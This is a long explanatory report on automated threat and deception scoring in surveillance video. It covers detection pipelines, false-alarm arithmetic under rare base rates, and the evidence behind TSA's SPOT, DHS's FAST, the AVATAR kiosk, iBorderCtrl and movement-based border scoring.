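# Automated threat scoring of people from surveillance video: accuracy, false alarms and civil liberties

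## How a camera image becomes a threat score, and how its errors are counted

Automated threat scoring uses software to rate people or scenes on surveillance video by how likely they are to be a threat. Some border agencies, police forces and venues run it on live camera feeds. The software computes a threat score, which may be a number or a category. When the score passes a preset threshold, staff receive an alert and one of them decides what to do. The case for threat scoring starts with operators' limited time. *Recognizing people and their activities in surveillance video*, a 2016 paper by Gorodnichy, Bissessar and colleagues from the Canada Border Services Agency and two universities, describes cameras that record millions of hours a day and operators who miss events because they lack time to look. Most of the case against it concerns two kinds of error, missing threats and flagging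 harmless people.

### From picture to alert

*Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (Warnasooriya, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that its authors built at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. It is designed to detect people who are falling, lying or sitting on the floor, or fighting, and it illustrates every step from camera image to threat score.

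A detection network called YOLO first draws a box around every person it finds in each video frame and marks seventeen points on the body, from the nose to the ankles. The software cuts out each box with a margin of ten pixels, resizes the cut-out to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, a model that converts a picture or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. A picture and a fitting description get similar lists. CLIP has already converted four sentences, one for each kind of event. A person's score is the similarity between the cut-out and the sentence that fits it best, and the frame's score is the highest score of anyone in it. The software then smooths the scores over neighbouring frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alert, and compares the result with a threshold of 0.7. A person who scores above the threshold appears in a red box on the operator's screen.

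Other systems use different steps between the image and the score. Many link a person's boxes from one frame to the next into a path, because a single picture cannot show loitering or walking against the flow. This tracking fails easily in a crowd, where people blur as they move and hide one another. The score may be based on body points, the path, the face, or objects such as a bag. The Bangkok design computes its score from the cut-out picture and does not use the seventeen body points.

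Because each frame's score is the highest of the four similarities, someone sitting on the floor can score as high as someone in a fight. The 0.7 threshold also does not represent a 70% probability. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026), a study of software that works from body points, likewise describes the scores as uncalibrated, which means the system relies entirely on a well-chosen threshold. Warnasooriya's team picked 0.7 by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the best AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. That is an odd criterion, since AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and does not depend on which one the operator picks.

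The system reached an AUROC of 84% on footage from the university's own buildings, with seven videos held back for testing. It also ran on five live feeds near the lifts on one floor. Warnasooriya and colleagues report its speed and stable operation on those feeds but do not give a count of false alerts.

In British live face matching, a police officer makes the final decision on whether to approach someone after a potential match, as the Home Office explained in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). In *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, a test by the US standards institute NIST, Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) insisted that watchlist searches need a human reviewer. They reasoned that operators therefore have to tune the software to produce no more alerts than the available staff can check, so the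 threshold depends partly on staffing. They also pointed out that reviewers make mistakes, so the error rate that matters is the combined rate of software and staff. Causes of these mistakes include boredom, where real hits are rare, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

### What the score measures

Software sold for spotting threats may be measuring any of four quite different things.

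Live face matching compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the stored faces of wanted or monitored people, and produces a similarity score. The software does not judge whether someone is dangerous; whoever compiled the watchlist has already done that. Identity documents can usually show whether an alert was right.

Behaviour detection looks for predefined movements or events, such as a kick, a fall or entry to a forbidden zone. The Bangkok paper describes behaviour detection, despite "anomaly detection" in its title, because its four sentences describe in advance what the software should find. Staff can check an alert by replaying the video, though they may still disagree about whether a shove was playful.

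Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from the patterns the software has learned as normal. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested how well those patterns carry over between four public collections of surveillance footage. The detectors stored normal frames from one collection as a reference and scored test frames by their distance from the nearest reference frames. The AUROC averaged 0.704 on footage from the same collection and 0.499 on footage from the others, about the same as a coin flip (0.5). These were simple detectors that looked at whole frames, and software trained end to end might do better. Better detection would not answer another of Rashidi's objections, that "Rarity is not threat", because the "anomalies" in these collections are things like a bicycle on a footpath or a person running.

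Software may also try to infer intent or emotion. The Home Office calls technology "inferential" if it analyses the body and its movements to infer a person's emotions or actions. Its examples include a collapsed person, someone pacing at a known suicide spot, and untruthfulness in a polygraph test. The category is broad because it includes things that can't be seen on video, such as untruthfulness, as well as visible events such as a collapse.

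Testers mark the software's answers against ground truth, the record of what was really the case. Nobody can observe a hostile intention or an emotion directly, so testers use a substitute: the instruction they gave an actor, the impression of people who watched the clip, or the person's own account. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), writing about voices, treats these as observations of different things. Even perfect agreement among listeners about how a voice sounds would not establish what the actor was told to express. For faces, *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) cites average agreement between annotators of around 60%. Weak ground truth can also make software look more accurate than it is. In research on detecting lies from words, the meta-analysis in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026)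 associates unverifiable labels with reported accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher.

Even software that read emotion perfectly could not identify a threat from emotion alone, because people show the same signs for reasons unrelated to an attack. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US national academies, gives the examples of travellers who are nervous because they are late or excited about meeting someone, who fidget because of back pain, or who lie about their travel plans to hide an affair. The study found no facial sign specific to planning or committing an attack. Campus Technology's *Report Casts Doubt on Anti-terrorism Tools* (2008) quotes the study committee as saying there was "no scientific consensus" on whether behavioural surveillance was ready for use in counterterrorism.

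The same committee did accept that particular facial movements go with basic emotions such as anger and fear, but later work has weakened that claim. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and other experts reviewed more than 1,000 papers and found that people do not always show the same emotion in the same way, and that the same expression does not reliably indicate the same emotion. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied photographs of actors and found varied faces where the older theory predicts a standard one for each emotion.

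### Counting the errors

When it is known whether a person or scene was a real threat, the software's result can be classed as one of four outcomes. A real threat either triggers an alert (a true alert) or doesn't (a miss). A harmless person or scene either triggers an alert (a false alert) or doesn't (a correct pass). The measures in this field are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

| Measure | Calculation |
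|---|---|
| Base rate | real threats ÷ everyone observed |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all real threats |
| False positive rate | false alerts ÷ all harmless people |
| False alert share | false alerts ÷ all alerts |

People often confuse the false positive rate with the false alert share. The false positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of harmless people in the crowd, which is huge. The false alert share is the number of false alerts divided by the total number of alerts, which is small. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of being flagged needs the false positive rate, while an officer looking at an alert needs the false alert share. Counts of alerts alone, such as those from the Paris 2024 Olympics, are enough to calculate only the false alert share.

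An alert is useful if it is correct and gives staff something to act on. If software detects that someone is running, and the person is running for a train, the alert is correct but staff have no reason to act.

Misses are harder to count than false alerts. Staff discover a false alert when they check it, but a missed threat leaves no entry in the log, and Gorodnichy and colleagues note that misses cannot be measured in most operational settings. A week without alerts may mean that no threats appeared or that the system missed them. Testers can count misses only by planting known targets in the crowd or by having people watch all of the footage.

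The number of false alerts also depends on what counts as one alert. Rashidi reports a median of 31,931 false alerts an hour at a threshold that catches 90% of abnormal frames. This counts each wrongly flagged frame separately, and at ten frames a second an hour has only 36,000 frames. Working software would merge a run of flagged frames into one alert, but the error rate per frame is still very high. On unfamiliar scenes the median was 32,456, or 90% of the frames in an hour, which is what flagging nine frames in ten at random would produce.

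### Rare threats and Bayes' rule

How far to believe an alert depends heavily on how rare threats are. Bayes' rule gives the relation, with $T$ for a real threat, $H$ for a harmless person and $A$ for an alert:

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

If 100,000 people pass a station's cameras in a day and ten of them are real threats, the base rate is 0.01%. Software that detects 90% of threats and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag nine of the ten threats and miss one. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless people. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine (0.9%) would be correct. The false alert share would be 99.1%, although the false positive rate is only 1%.

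For three in four alerts to be correct, the system could raise at most three false alerts alongside its nine true ones. Three false alerts among 99,990 harmless people is a false positive rate of 0.003%, over 300 times lower than the rate in the example.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through the same arithmetic for lie detector tests of government staff. In its example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is better than any real polygraph. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent, depending on the threshold. The number of false alerts per true one depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, and the base rate had by far the largest effect. Among criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty, about 81% of the people one test flagged were guilty, but with the same test that share fell to about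 0.4% when one person in 1,000 was deceptive.

Fights and falls are far more common than terrorists, so software that looks for them would be right in a larger share of its alerts. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people at the station did something that counts as a threat, the same software would raise 900 true alerts and 990 false ones, and nearly half would be right. The share of correct alerts therefore depends on what the operator counts as a threat.

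Supporters can also reply that an alert is only a reason to look. In the original example, an alert raises the odds that a person is a threat ninetyfold, and the number of people to check falls from 100,000 to about 1,000. That may be worthwhile if the check is a glance at a screen, but it is hard to defend if the check is a search or an arrest. Gorodnichy and colleagues considered that even a system with more than 90% false alerts could help investigators who search recordings after an event, when no one is about to be stopped. For live watchlists, Grother and colleagues considered a very low chance of encountering a listed person a reason against deployment, unless missing that person would do great harm. Travellers may be more tolerant of false alarms than critics expect. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes large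 numbers of false positives as a certainty in mass screening and a danger to fundamental rights, but its experiment found their acceptability "surprisingly high" in both travel settings.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that the more attributes a system monitors, the more innocent people match several of them by chance. In the simplest case, where any one match triggers an alert, ten independent detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag 9.6% of innocent people.

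### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds 1,000 false alerts a day intolerable can raise the threshold. Fewer harmless people will pass it, and so will fewer threats. To see the exchange rate, suppose that the scores of harmless people and those of real threats each form a bell curve of the same width, the simplification that the National Research Council used in its polygraph calculations. Place the curves so that one threshold reproduces the station example. The same software at other thresholds would then perform like this:

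| False positive rate | Threats detected, of 10 | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 2.6 | 1 | 72% |

In the bottom row, nearly three in four alerts are right, but the software misses more than seven in ten threats. Catching nine threats with only three false alerts would require better software or better cameras, not just a different threshold. Real curves have other shapes, so the exact figures would differ, but raising the threshold would still reduce false alerts and increase missed threats. Gorodnichy and colleagues report that in a 2012 public competition using airport footage, every system that looked for running people missed more than 80% of them when set to give less than one false alert an hour.

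Some common methods for choosing a threshold obscure how often harmless people are flagged. The F1 score, for example, balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of threats detected, but ignores harmless cases that correctly raise no alert. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* therefore adds a third term, the share of harmless cases that raise no alert, so that a high false positive rate lowers the score.

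### How "99% accurate" software is wrong most of the time

Accuracy, in the usual statistical sense, is the share of all decisions that are correct. At the station, the software makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 98,999 right: nine true alerts and about 98,990 correct passes. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate even though 99% of its alerts are wrong. Software that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

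A vendor can reach a similar figure by choosing the test set. If the same software is tested on 100 threats and 100 harmless people, it raises 90 true alerts and one false one, so 99% of its alerts are right. Test collections often have this sort of mixture. Abnormal frames make up a third of the Bangkok footage and between 6% and 82% of the four collections Rashidi used. To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know the base rate in the test, the threshold, and whether "accurate" refers to people, frames or alerts.

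### From simulation to routine use

The strength of the evidence also depends on where the software was tested. Simulation is the weakest evidence because its designer decides what a threat looks like. Tests with actors use real people and real cameras, but the actors perform what the tester had in mind. Recorded footage shows ordinary behaviour, usually in clips that someone selected. A field trial, with live cameras and the ordinary public, is the first stage at which threats occur at their true base rate. Routine use adds bad weather, dirty lenses and tired staff.

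The Canada Border Services Agency turned this kind of ordering into a formal procedure in its PROVE-IT projects, which ran from June 2011 to May 2013. *Face Recognition and Event Detection in Video* (Bissessar, Choy and colleagues, 2014) summarises the projects. The agency started from a nine-level scale of technology readiness, on which level 1 means that the basic principles have been observed and level 9 that the finished system has worked in the field over the full range of expected conditions. In the 2016 account by Gorodnichy and colleagues, a review of literature and products could establish readiness up to level 3, tests on recorded footage up to level 6, and tests on live operational cameras with their actual users up to level 8. On this scale, even excellent results on recorded footage could not show that a product was ready to deploy. Public test footage also tends to give optimistic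 results, according to the same paper, because it lacks the compression damage common in working camera networks.

The agency graded each task separately for each setting, from a traveller standing at a counter to a crowd outdoors. In the 2016 version, detecting that someone had crossed a virtual line was ready for immediate use in every indoor setting. Loitering detection was ready at a counter and needed up to a year of configuration in a single-file passage, but the agency did not expect it within five years in a busy passage or a hall. Detecting abandoned bags was three to five years away even at a counter, and only for large bags. Watchlist matching with a plain yes-or-no result was also three to five years away at a counter, and more than five in a passage or hall. Software has improved greatly since, so these grades are out of date. Grading by setting still makes sense, and Rashidi's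 recent result on unfamiliar scenes supports it.

The 2016 grades put facial expression analysis "for emotion / intent recognition" at one to three years from readiness at a counter, ahead of the yes-or-no watchlist. That may have been a fair engineering judgment, since a face at a counter is close and well lit. But the grading method is limited because it doesn't test whether the software measures what its users want to know. Even a correctly read expression may reveal nothing about what the traveller intends.

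## Reading hostile intent and deception at airports and borders

Several agencies have tried to judge from a traveller's face, voice or movements whether that person is lying or means harm. The largest attempt, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), relied on human observers. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, had officers watch the queues and add up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. SPOT ran for about a decade and left records of what happened to the people its officers picked out. Other projects gave much the same task to sensors and software.

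### SPOT's points system

TSA first tried SPOT in October 2003 and introduced it at 42 airports in fiscal 2007. By fiscal 2012, the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and TSA had spent about $900 million on it, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

Officers worked in pairs, scanning the queue, exchanging a few words with passengers and comparing each one with what was usual at that checkpoint. TSA estimated that an average passenger took less than 30 seconds to assess. Anyone whose points reached a first threshold went, with any travelling companions, through a pat-down, a bag search, a document check and a "casual conversation", which together took 13 minutes on average. The officers kept adding points while they talked. If the total passed a second threshold, or they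 found something like a forged document, they called the police.

TSA kept the list of signs secret until The Intercept (2015) obtained a copy. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms scored one point each. Arrogance, rigid posture and a "cold penetrating stare" scored two each, and appearing to be in disguise scored three. Officers subtracted two points for an apparent married couple if both were over 55, and one point for a woman over 55 or a man aged 65 or older. They could add more points after the search for such things as almanacs, a large number of prepaid phone cards or fast blinking.

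In TSA's own data, officers recorded one or more of these behaviours in only about 8% of passengers chosen at random, although a former manager in the programme told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several. The officers may have applied the definitions more strictly than the manager believed, or they may not have looked very hard at people whom nobody suspected.

### The 2011 validation study

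In 2007 the research directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to test whether the points identified the right people. The contractor could not count terrorists, so it used forged documents, other serious prohibited or illegal items, and arrests as proxies. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports put 71,589 randomly selected passengers through referral screening. The contractor compared the results with those for 23,265 passengers whom officers referred on points.

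Larry Willis, the programme manager, told a House subcommittee that SPOT was nine times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk traveller (*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*, 2011). DHS also used the randomly screened group to estimate the base rates. About one traveller in 750 had at least one of the outcomes, one in 2,000 carried forged documents, and police arrested one in 10,000.

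If the factor of nine applies to the combined outcome, DHS's figures imply that only about 1.2% of the passengers referred on points had a forged document or a prohibited item or were arrested. The arrest rate also implies only about seven arrests in the entire random group, so any ratio based on them is uncertain.

GAO reported that SPOT's advantage over random selection ranged from 4 to 52 times, depending on the outcome, and concluded that the study could not show that SPOT worked. Its most damaging objection was that passengers referred under SPOT entered the search already at the first point threshold, while randomly selected passengers entered with few points or none. Both groups faced the same second threshold for a call to the police, so the SPOT group had more of the police encounters needed for an arrest. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for matters such as outstanding warrants,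 public drunkenness and suspected illegal entry, while every arrest in the random group involved forged documents or prohibited items. GAO wrote that, with arrests left out, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" to find such documents and items, which seems inconsistent with a reported advantage of at least 4 times.

The officers also knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Many of these selections were not actually random. At one airport officers called out whatever number came into their heads and picked the passenger in that position, and local managers elsewhere exempted types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months. The study collected 61% of its random data between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of its SPOT data,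 so differences between summer travellers and others could have affected the comparison.

In a second part of the study, the contractor reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with the bad outcomes. GAO repeated the analysis with the full set of referrals and found 18 such signs, but it also found 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. Officers were adding points for those signs too. DHS replied that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors. GAO itself thought the records were too poor for this sort of analysis, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, so neither count deserves much weight.

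In two years of ordinary operation at 49 airports, the programme's officers made about 61,000 referrals. They called the police in about 8,700 cases, and the police arrested 365 people. If an arrest is the test of a correct referral, 99.4% of referrals were false alarms. Arrests are an imperfect test, since they include people who are no threat to an aircraft, such as a man wanted on an old warrant, and leave out some people who deserve a second look. TSA officials said they had passed on between 50 and 60 referrals for investigation of possible links to terrorism, but they could not document the number and rarely learned how the investigations ended.

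Scoring also varied widely among officers. Their referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers were not linked to any referral in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO could measure.

### What observers can see

SPOT was based on the assumptions that people who intend harm show it and that a trained observer can notice. There is little research on the first assumption, because hardly anyone has studied people on their way to commit an attack. Lying has been studied much more, and the four meta-analyses that GAO reviewed, which drew on more than 400 studies, found that human observers could tell whether someone was lying 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Observers trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better. The cues that researchers have studied most, such as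 fidgeting, shifts of posture and avoiding eye contact, were only weakly linked to deception. Experiments suggest that liars move their hands and feet less than other people, contrary to popular belief.

DHS objected that most of this research concerned trivial lies told in laboratories. The objection has some force, because someone carrying a bomb would be under far greater strain, and it is the best argument for SPOT. GAO answered that the meta-analyses included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS also said that its own supporting research was unpublished for security reasons, so outside scientists could hardly evaluate it. Even the 12 experts whom DHS convened to review the validation study did not see its data or its full report.

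In a small 2010 study that came closer to airport conditions, researchers examined a similar programme in another country. Security staff questioned passengers picked for their behaviour more often than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people who had similar physical attributes, and they attributed the original result to profiling.

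DHS also replied that SPOT looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress and sent people who showed them to a closer check, and that it did not try to identify liars or terrorists. Developers of automated systems have used this argument ever since. DHS cited the National Research Council's 2008 study, which had found the scientific support for reading mental states strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for highly complex states. But the same passage undercuts SPOT's stated purpose, because TSA's strategic plan required officers to look for people "with the intent to do harm".

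The reply does lower the standard a score has to meet. A bag search after a referral can establish whether the bag contains a weapon. The search is still an imposition on the 99 in 100 people who had nothing to find, and it does not fall on everyone equally. A TSA inquiry at Newark found that one manager had directed profiling on a limited basis, and TSA dismissed that manager. Investigators did not substantiate claims of racial profiling at Honolulu and Boston, though they found evidence of "appearance profiling" at Boston. Five of the 25 randomly selected officers GAO interviewed said they had seen profiling at their own airports. The referral database had no field for race, so nobody could settle the matter with figures. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that sued for the programme's records, called signs such as "appearing not to understand questions" unavoidably subjective. That sign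 would seem to count against anyone who speaks little English.

GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had valid evidence, and DHS disagreed. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. It counted only three as valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs. GAO later recorded that TSA ended behaviour detection as a separate programme in fiscal 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening.

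### FAST: sensors in place of observers

A machine might still do better than SPOT, because people tire, differ from one another and cannot measure a pulse from across a room. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008) describes research into whether computers and training could help screeners make better decisions. Its contact person was Larry Willis, who later presented the SPOT results to Congress. DHS ran a companion project, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), to detect what it called "malintent", the intention to cause harm.

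FAST borrowed the polygraph's theory that a guilty purpose disturbs the body, but it needed no straps or examiner, and people could walk past without stopping. Sensors a couple of metres away measured heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and steadiness of gaze, while cameras recorded facial expressions and body movements. DHS's 2008 privacy assessment, as quoted by the privacy campaign group EPIC, also listed pheromones among the data to be collected.

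To test the system, DHS told some participants to carry out a "disruptive act" and others to behave normally. After a 2008 role-play demonstration with about 140 volunteers, DHS reported preliminary accuracy of 78% for malintent and 80% for deception. Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* (*Nature*, 2011) that DHS claimed about 70% accuracy in laboratory tests. None of these figures shows how many innocent volunteers the system flagged.

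Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger he was encouraged to see DHS gather data before committing to a policy. But he doubted that volunteers playing a part resemble terrorists, and he noted that a fingerprint check at immigration is enough to raise most honest travellers' heart rates. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists rejected the theory outright, because nobody had shown that malicious intent has its own bodily signature. In Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, Aftergood compares the problem to poker, in which some players have no reliable "tell" and others have different ones. A 2008 review for the Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, had already found no scientific evidence that signals of fear or nervousness can reveal future behaviour or intent.

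DHS finished a first field test of FAST in March 2011 at a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. DHS would not name the venue and, according to EPIC, refused to release the results. EPIC noticed new FAST contracts in 2014 and sued for further records the next year. The false positive rate among ordinary visitors, the most important figure from the test, has never become public.

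*Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2012) criticizes this kind of screening with a calculation in which even 99.99% accuracy would produce 99 false accusations for every terrorist found. This implies about one terrorist per million people screened. At 70% accuracy, screening a million people would produce about 300,000 false alerts. The post says the 70% came from field tests, but it came from the laboratory, so the figure for real visitors could be higher or lower.

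### AVATAR: a kiosk that asks questions

FAST observed people without questioning them. Researchers at the University of Arizona thought questions would help, since a liar has to invent answers and keep them consistent. They built a kiosk called the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time (AVATAR). An animated face on a screen interviews the traveller while sensors record the voice, eyes and body. The software looks for changes that suggest stress or mental effort.

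GAO cited an early paper on this kiosk among attempts to overcome human fatigue and bias. The 2011 paper, by Jay Nunamaker, Douglas Derrick and colleagues, reported three studies. In the first, people found male animated interviewers more powerful, and female or smiling ones more likeable. The second used vocal pitch as a measure of stress and deception, and the third combined the animated interviewer and voice measurement in a kiosk that asked questions and measured the spoken answers. This work was groundwork for a product and did not test whether the kiosk could pick out smugglers at a border.

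The developers later took AVATAR to the border crossing at Nogales, Arizona, and to Bucharest airport. Press reports in 2018 put its accuracy at 60% to 75%, and sometimes 80%. In trials on real travellers, unlike in role-play, nobody knows who is lying. The Nogales kiosk interviewed applicants to a trusted-traveller scheme, who are mostly honest and have every reason to tell the truth. Such a trial can show how many honest people the software flags, but very little about how many liars it misses. No border agency is known to have adopted AVATAR for routine screening.

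### iBorderCtrl: scoring a face by webcam

The European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Travellers from outside the EU would register at home before their trip, upload their documents and sit in front of a webcam while an animated border guard asked them questions, such as what they had in their suitcase. Software would then score their faces for deceit. At the border, a human guard would see that score along with the results of document, fingerprint and face checks.

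Manchester Metropolitan University built the deception module from an earlier system, Silent Talker. One set of neural networks found the eyes and other features in each video frame. Others tracked small movements, such as a shift of gaze, over short intervals, and a final network converted the pattern into a score. The theory was that lying produces a combination of tiny movements too complex for a human observer to notice. The networks learn this combination from examples, so the theory does not specify in advance which movements matter. This makes the theory hard to test except by checking the system's results.

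The published results came from about thirty people. In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018), James O'Shea, Keeley Crockett and colleagues asked volunteers to pack a suitcase and answer the animated guard's questions, with some telling the truth and others lying. The software was right about 75% of the time. Crockett told *New Scientist* she was confident of reaching 85%. With thirty people, a result of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. The false positive rate is even less certain because it is based only on the honest participants, about half the group.

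Suppose the 75% is nevertheless right and applies equally to honest and lying travellers. The software would then flag 250,000 of a million honest travellers, or 150,000 at the hoped-for 85%. If another 1,000 travellers were lying, the software at 75% would catch 750 of them, and about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct. If further questioning took 13 minutes per person, as long as a SPOT referral, questioning the 250,000 honest travellers alone would take about 54,000 hours.

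The project tried the system in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In 2019 the journalist Ludovica Jona took the interview at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four of her answers false. One case cannot establish an error rate, though four errors in 16 answers is consistent with 75% accuracy. The project ended that August without putting the system into routine use.

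Like DHS, the consortium argued that the deception score was one input among several and that a guard would make the decision. This defence is weaker here than it was for SPOT. A bag search resolves the suspicion that a score raises, but a guard who asks more questions about a traveller's plans often has nothing to check the answers against. The guard must then judge by demeanour, which people do with 54% accuracy. The guard would also know that the software had already marked the traveller as deceptive, which makes automation bias more likely.

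### The court case over the documents

In 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German politician who joined the European Parliament the following year, asked for iBorderCtrl's internal papers, including those on its ethics and legality. The European Research Executive Agency, which had funded the project on the EU's behalf, released some and withheld the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer sued.

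The EU's General Court ruled partly for each side in December 2021. It held that the agency had failed to deal with the request for documents on the project's authorisation, and that it had withheld ethical and legal material that the commercial exception did not cover. But it upheld the agency's refusal to release information about the technology and methods that the consortium had developed. Breyer had argued that the public needed to debate such research before it was finished. The court considered that the public interest lay mainly in the results, which the consortium was already required to publish. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

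The rulings concerned access to documents, and neither court decided whether scoring faces for deceit is lawful or accurate. The EU's AI Act later classified polygraphs and similar tools for border control as high-risk.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Computers now measure faces far better than they did when these projects began. GAO noted in 2013 that coding microexpressions, flashes of emotion lasting milliseconds, took hours of labour for seconds of video. Software has removed that obstacle, but what the expressions mean is still in doubt. Before automation, one study that GAO cited had found that they appeared in the upper or lower half of the face, but never both at once. Research by Barrett, Le Mau and their colleagues on how emotional expressions vary gives further reason for doubt.

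General-purpose AI models can also assess video and speech for deception without a fixed list of facial cues. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine tested this with more than 19,000 simulated judges across 12 experiments, using video or audio recordings of people who were either lying or telling the truth. In interrogation-style clips, the models identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements. At those rates, a border agency would catch most liars but also flag about 800,000 of every million honest travellers. When the clips showed people talking about friends, the models instead tended to judge the speakers truthful, so the setting affected their judgements more than it should have.

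Stronger models have come out since those experiments and may judge more evenly. For detecting deception from words alone, however, the 2026 meta-analysis of automated deception detection found a persistent ceiling on accuracy, and higher reported scores where nobody could verify who had lied. Better software cannot fix this lack of verification. Developers would have to test on travellers whose honesty had been independently established and report the false positive rate, which none of the border projects has done on a useful scale.

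## Scoring movement at borders: European border halls, Greek camps and the US land border

Cameras in a border hall can follow a traveller from the door to the passport desk, so software can score how people walk before anyone questions them. *A scoring algorithm for abnormal traveller behaviour in border crossing areas* (Vora, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that updates in real time. The algorithm checks for three patterns: turning for no apparent reason, unusual interest in security staff, and avoiding them. It was intended to make border crossings faster as well as safer, since staff could reserve the strictest checks for travellers whose behaviour looked suspicious.

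### From a walking path to a score

A similar method from the German Aerospace Center shows the arithmetic involved. Milbredt and Rudolph (2020), in *Detecting possibly threatening conspicuous human behaviour in airport terminals via movement categorization*, start with each passenger's position, recorded 12.5 times a second, and work out a velocity for each moment. From the velocities they compute three quantities. One is the average speed. Another is the stop-walk ratio, the number of readings below 0.4 metres per second divided by the number above. The third is the variability, which measures how far the velocities $v_i$ stray from their own average $\bar v$:

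$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |v_i - \bar v|^2$$

Variability is zero for someone who walks in a straight line at a steady pace. Someone who loops back to the starting point has an average velocity of zero, so their variability equals the square of their walking speed. At 1.15 metres per second that is 1.3225, which Milbredt and Rudolph used as the reference value for walking back and forth. They rescaled each passenger's variability to allow for walking speed and, at the widest setting they tested, flagged anyone with a result between 1.27 and 3.2.

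For a person who walks at a steady pace, the lower limit means that the software flags anyone who ends up no further from the starting point than about a fifth of the distance walked. That would include a passenger who goes back for a forgotten passport. Pauses also raise the variability, because stopping changes the velocity just as turning does. If the rescaling uses the average speed over the whole path, a passenger who walks in a straight line but stands still half the time gets 1.3225, the same value as for walking in a loop. An elderly traveller who rests on the way to the gate could therefore get a score similar to that of someone pacing. Milbredt and Rudolph noticed the effect in their own data, where some of the circling passengers had unusually high values because they had also stopped to wait.

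Milbredt and Rudolph tested the detector on a computer simulation of 1,705 passengers passing through a terminal in an hour, 57 of whom were labeled as walking back and forth. The detector found 56 of the 57. It also flagged 53 other passengers, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so 49% of its alerts were false. Widening the detector's limits to catch the last labeled passenger would have raised false alerts to 198. That passenger had actually crossed the hall without walking back and forth, so even the simulated data contained a labeling error. Milbredt and Rudolph also chose the limits using the same 1,705 passengers they tested the detector on, so it would probably perform worse on new passengers.

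One simulated passenger in 30 was a target, a far higher share than any airport would see. If one traveller in 100,000 were a real threat and walked this way, the same detector would raise about 3,300 false alerts for each true one.

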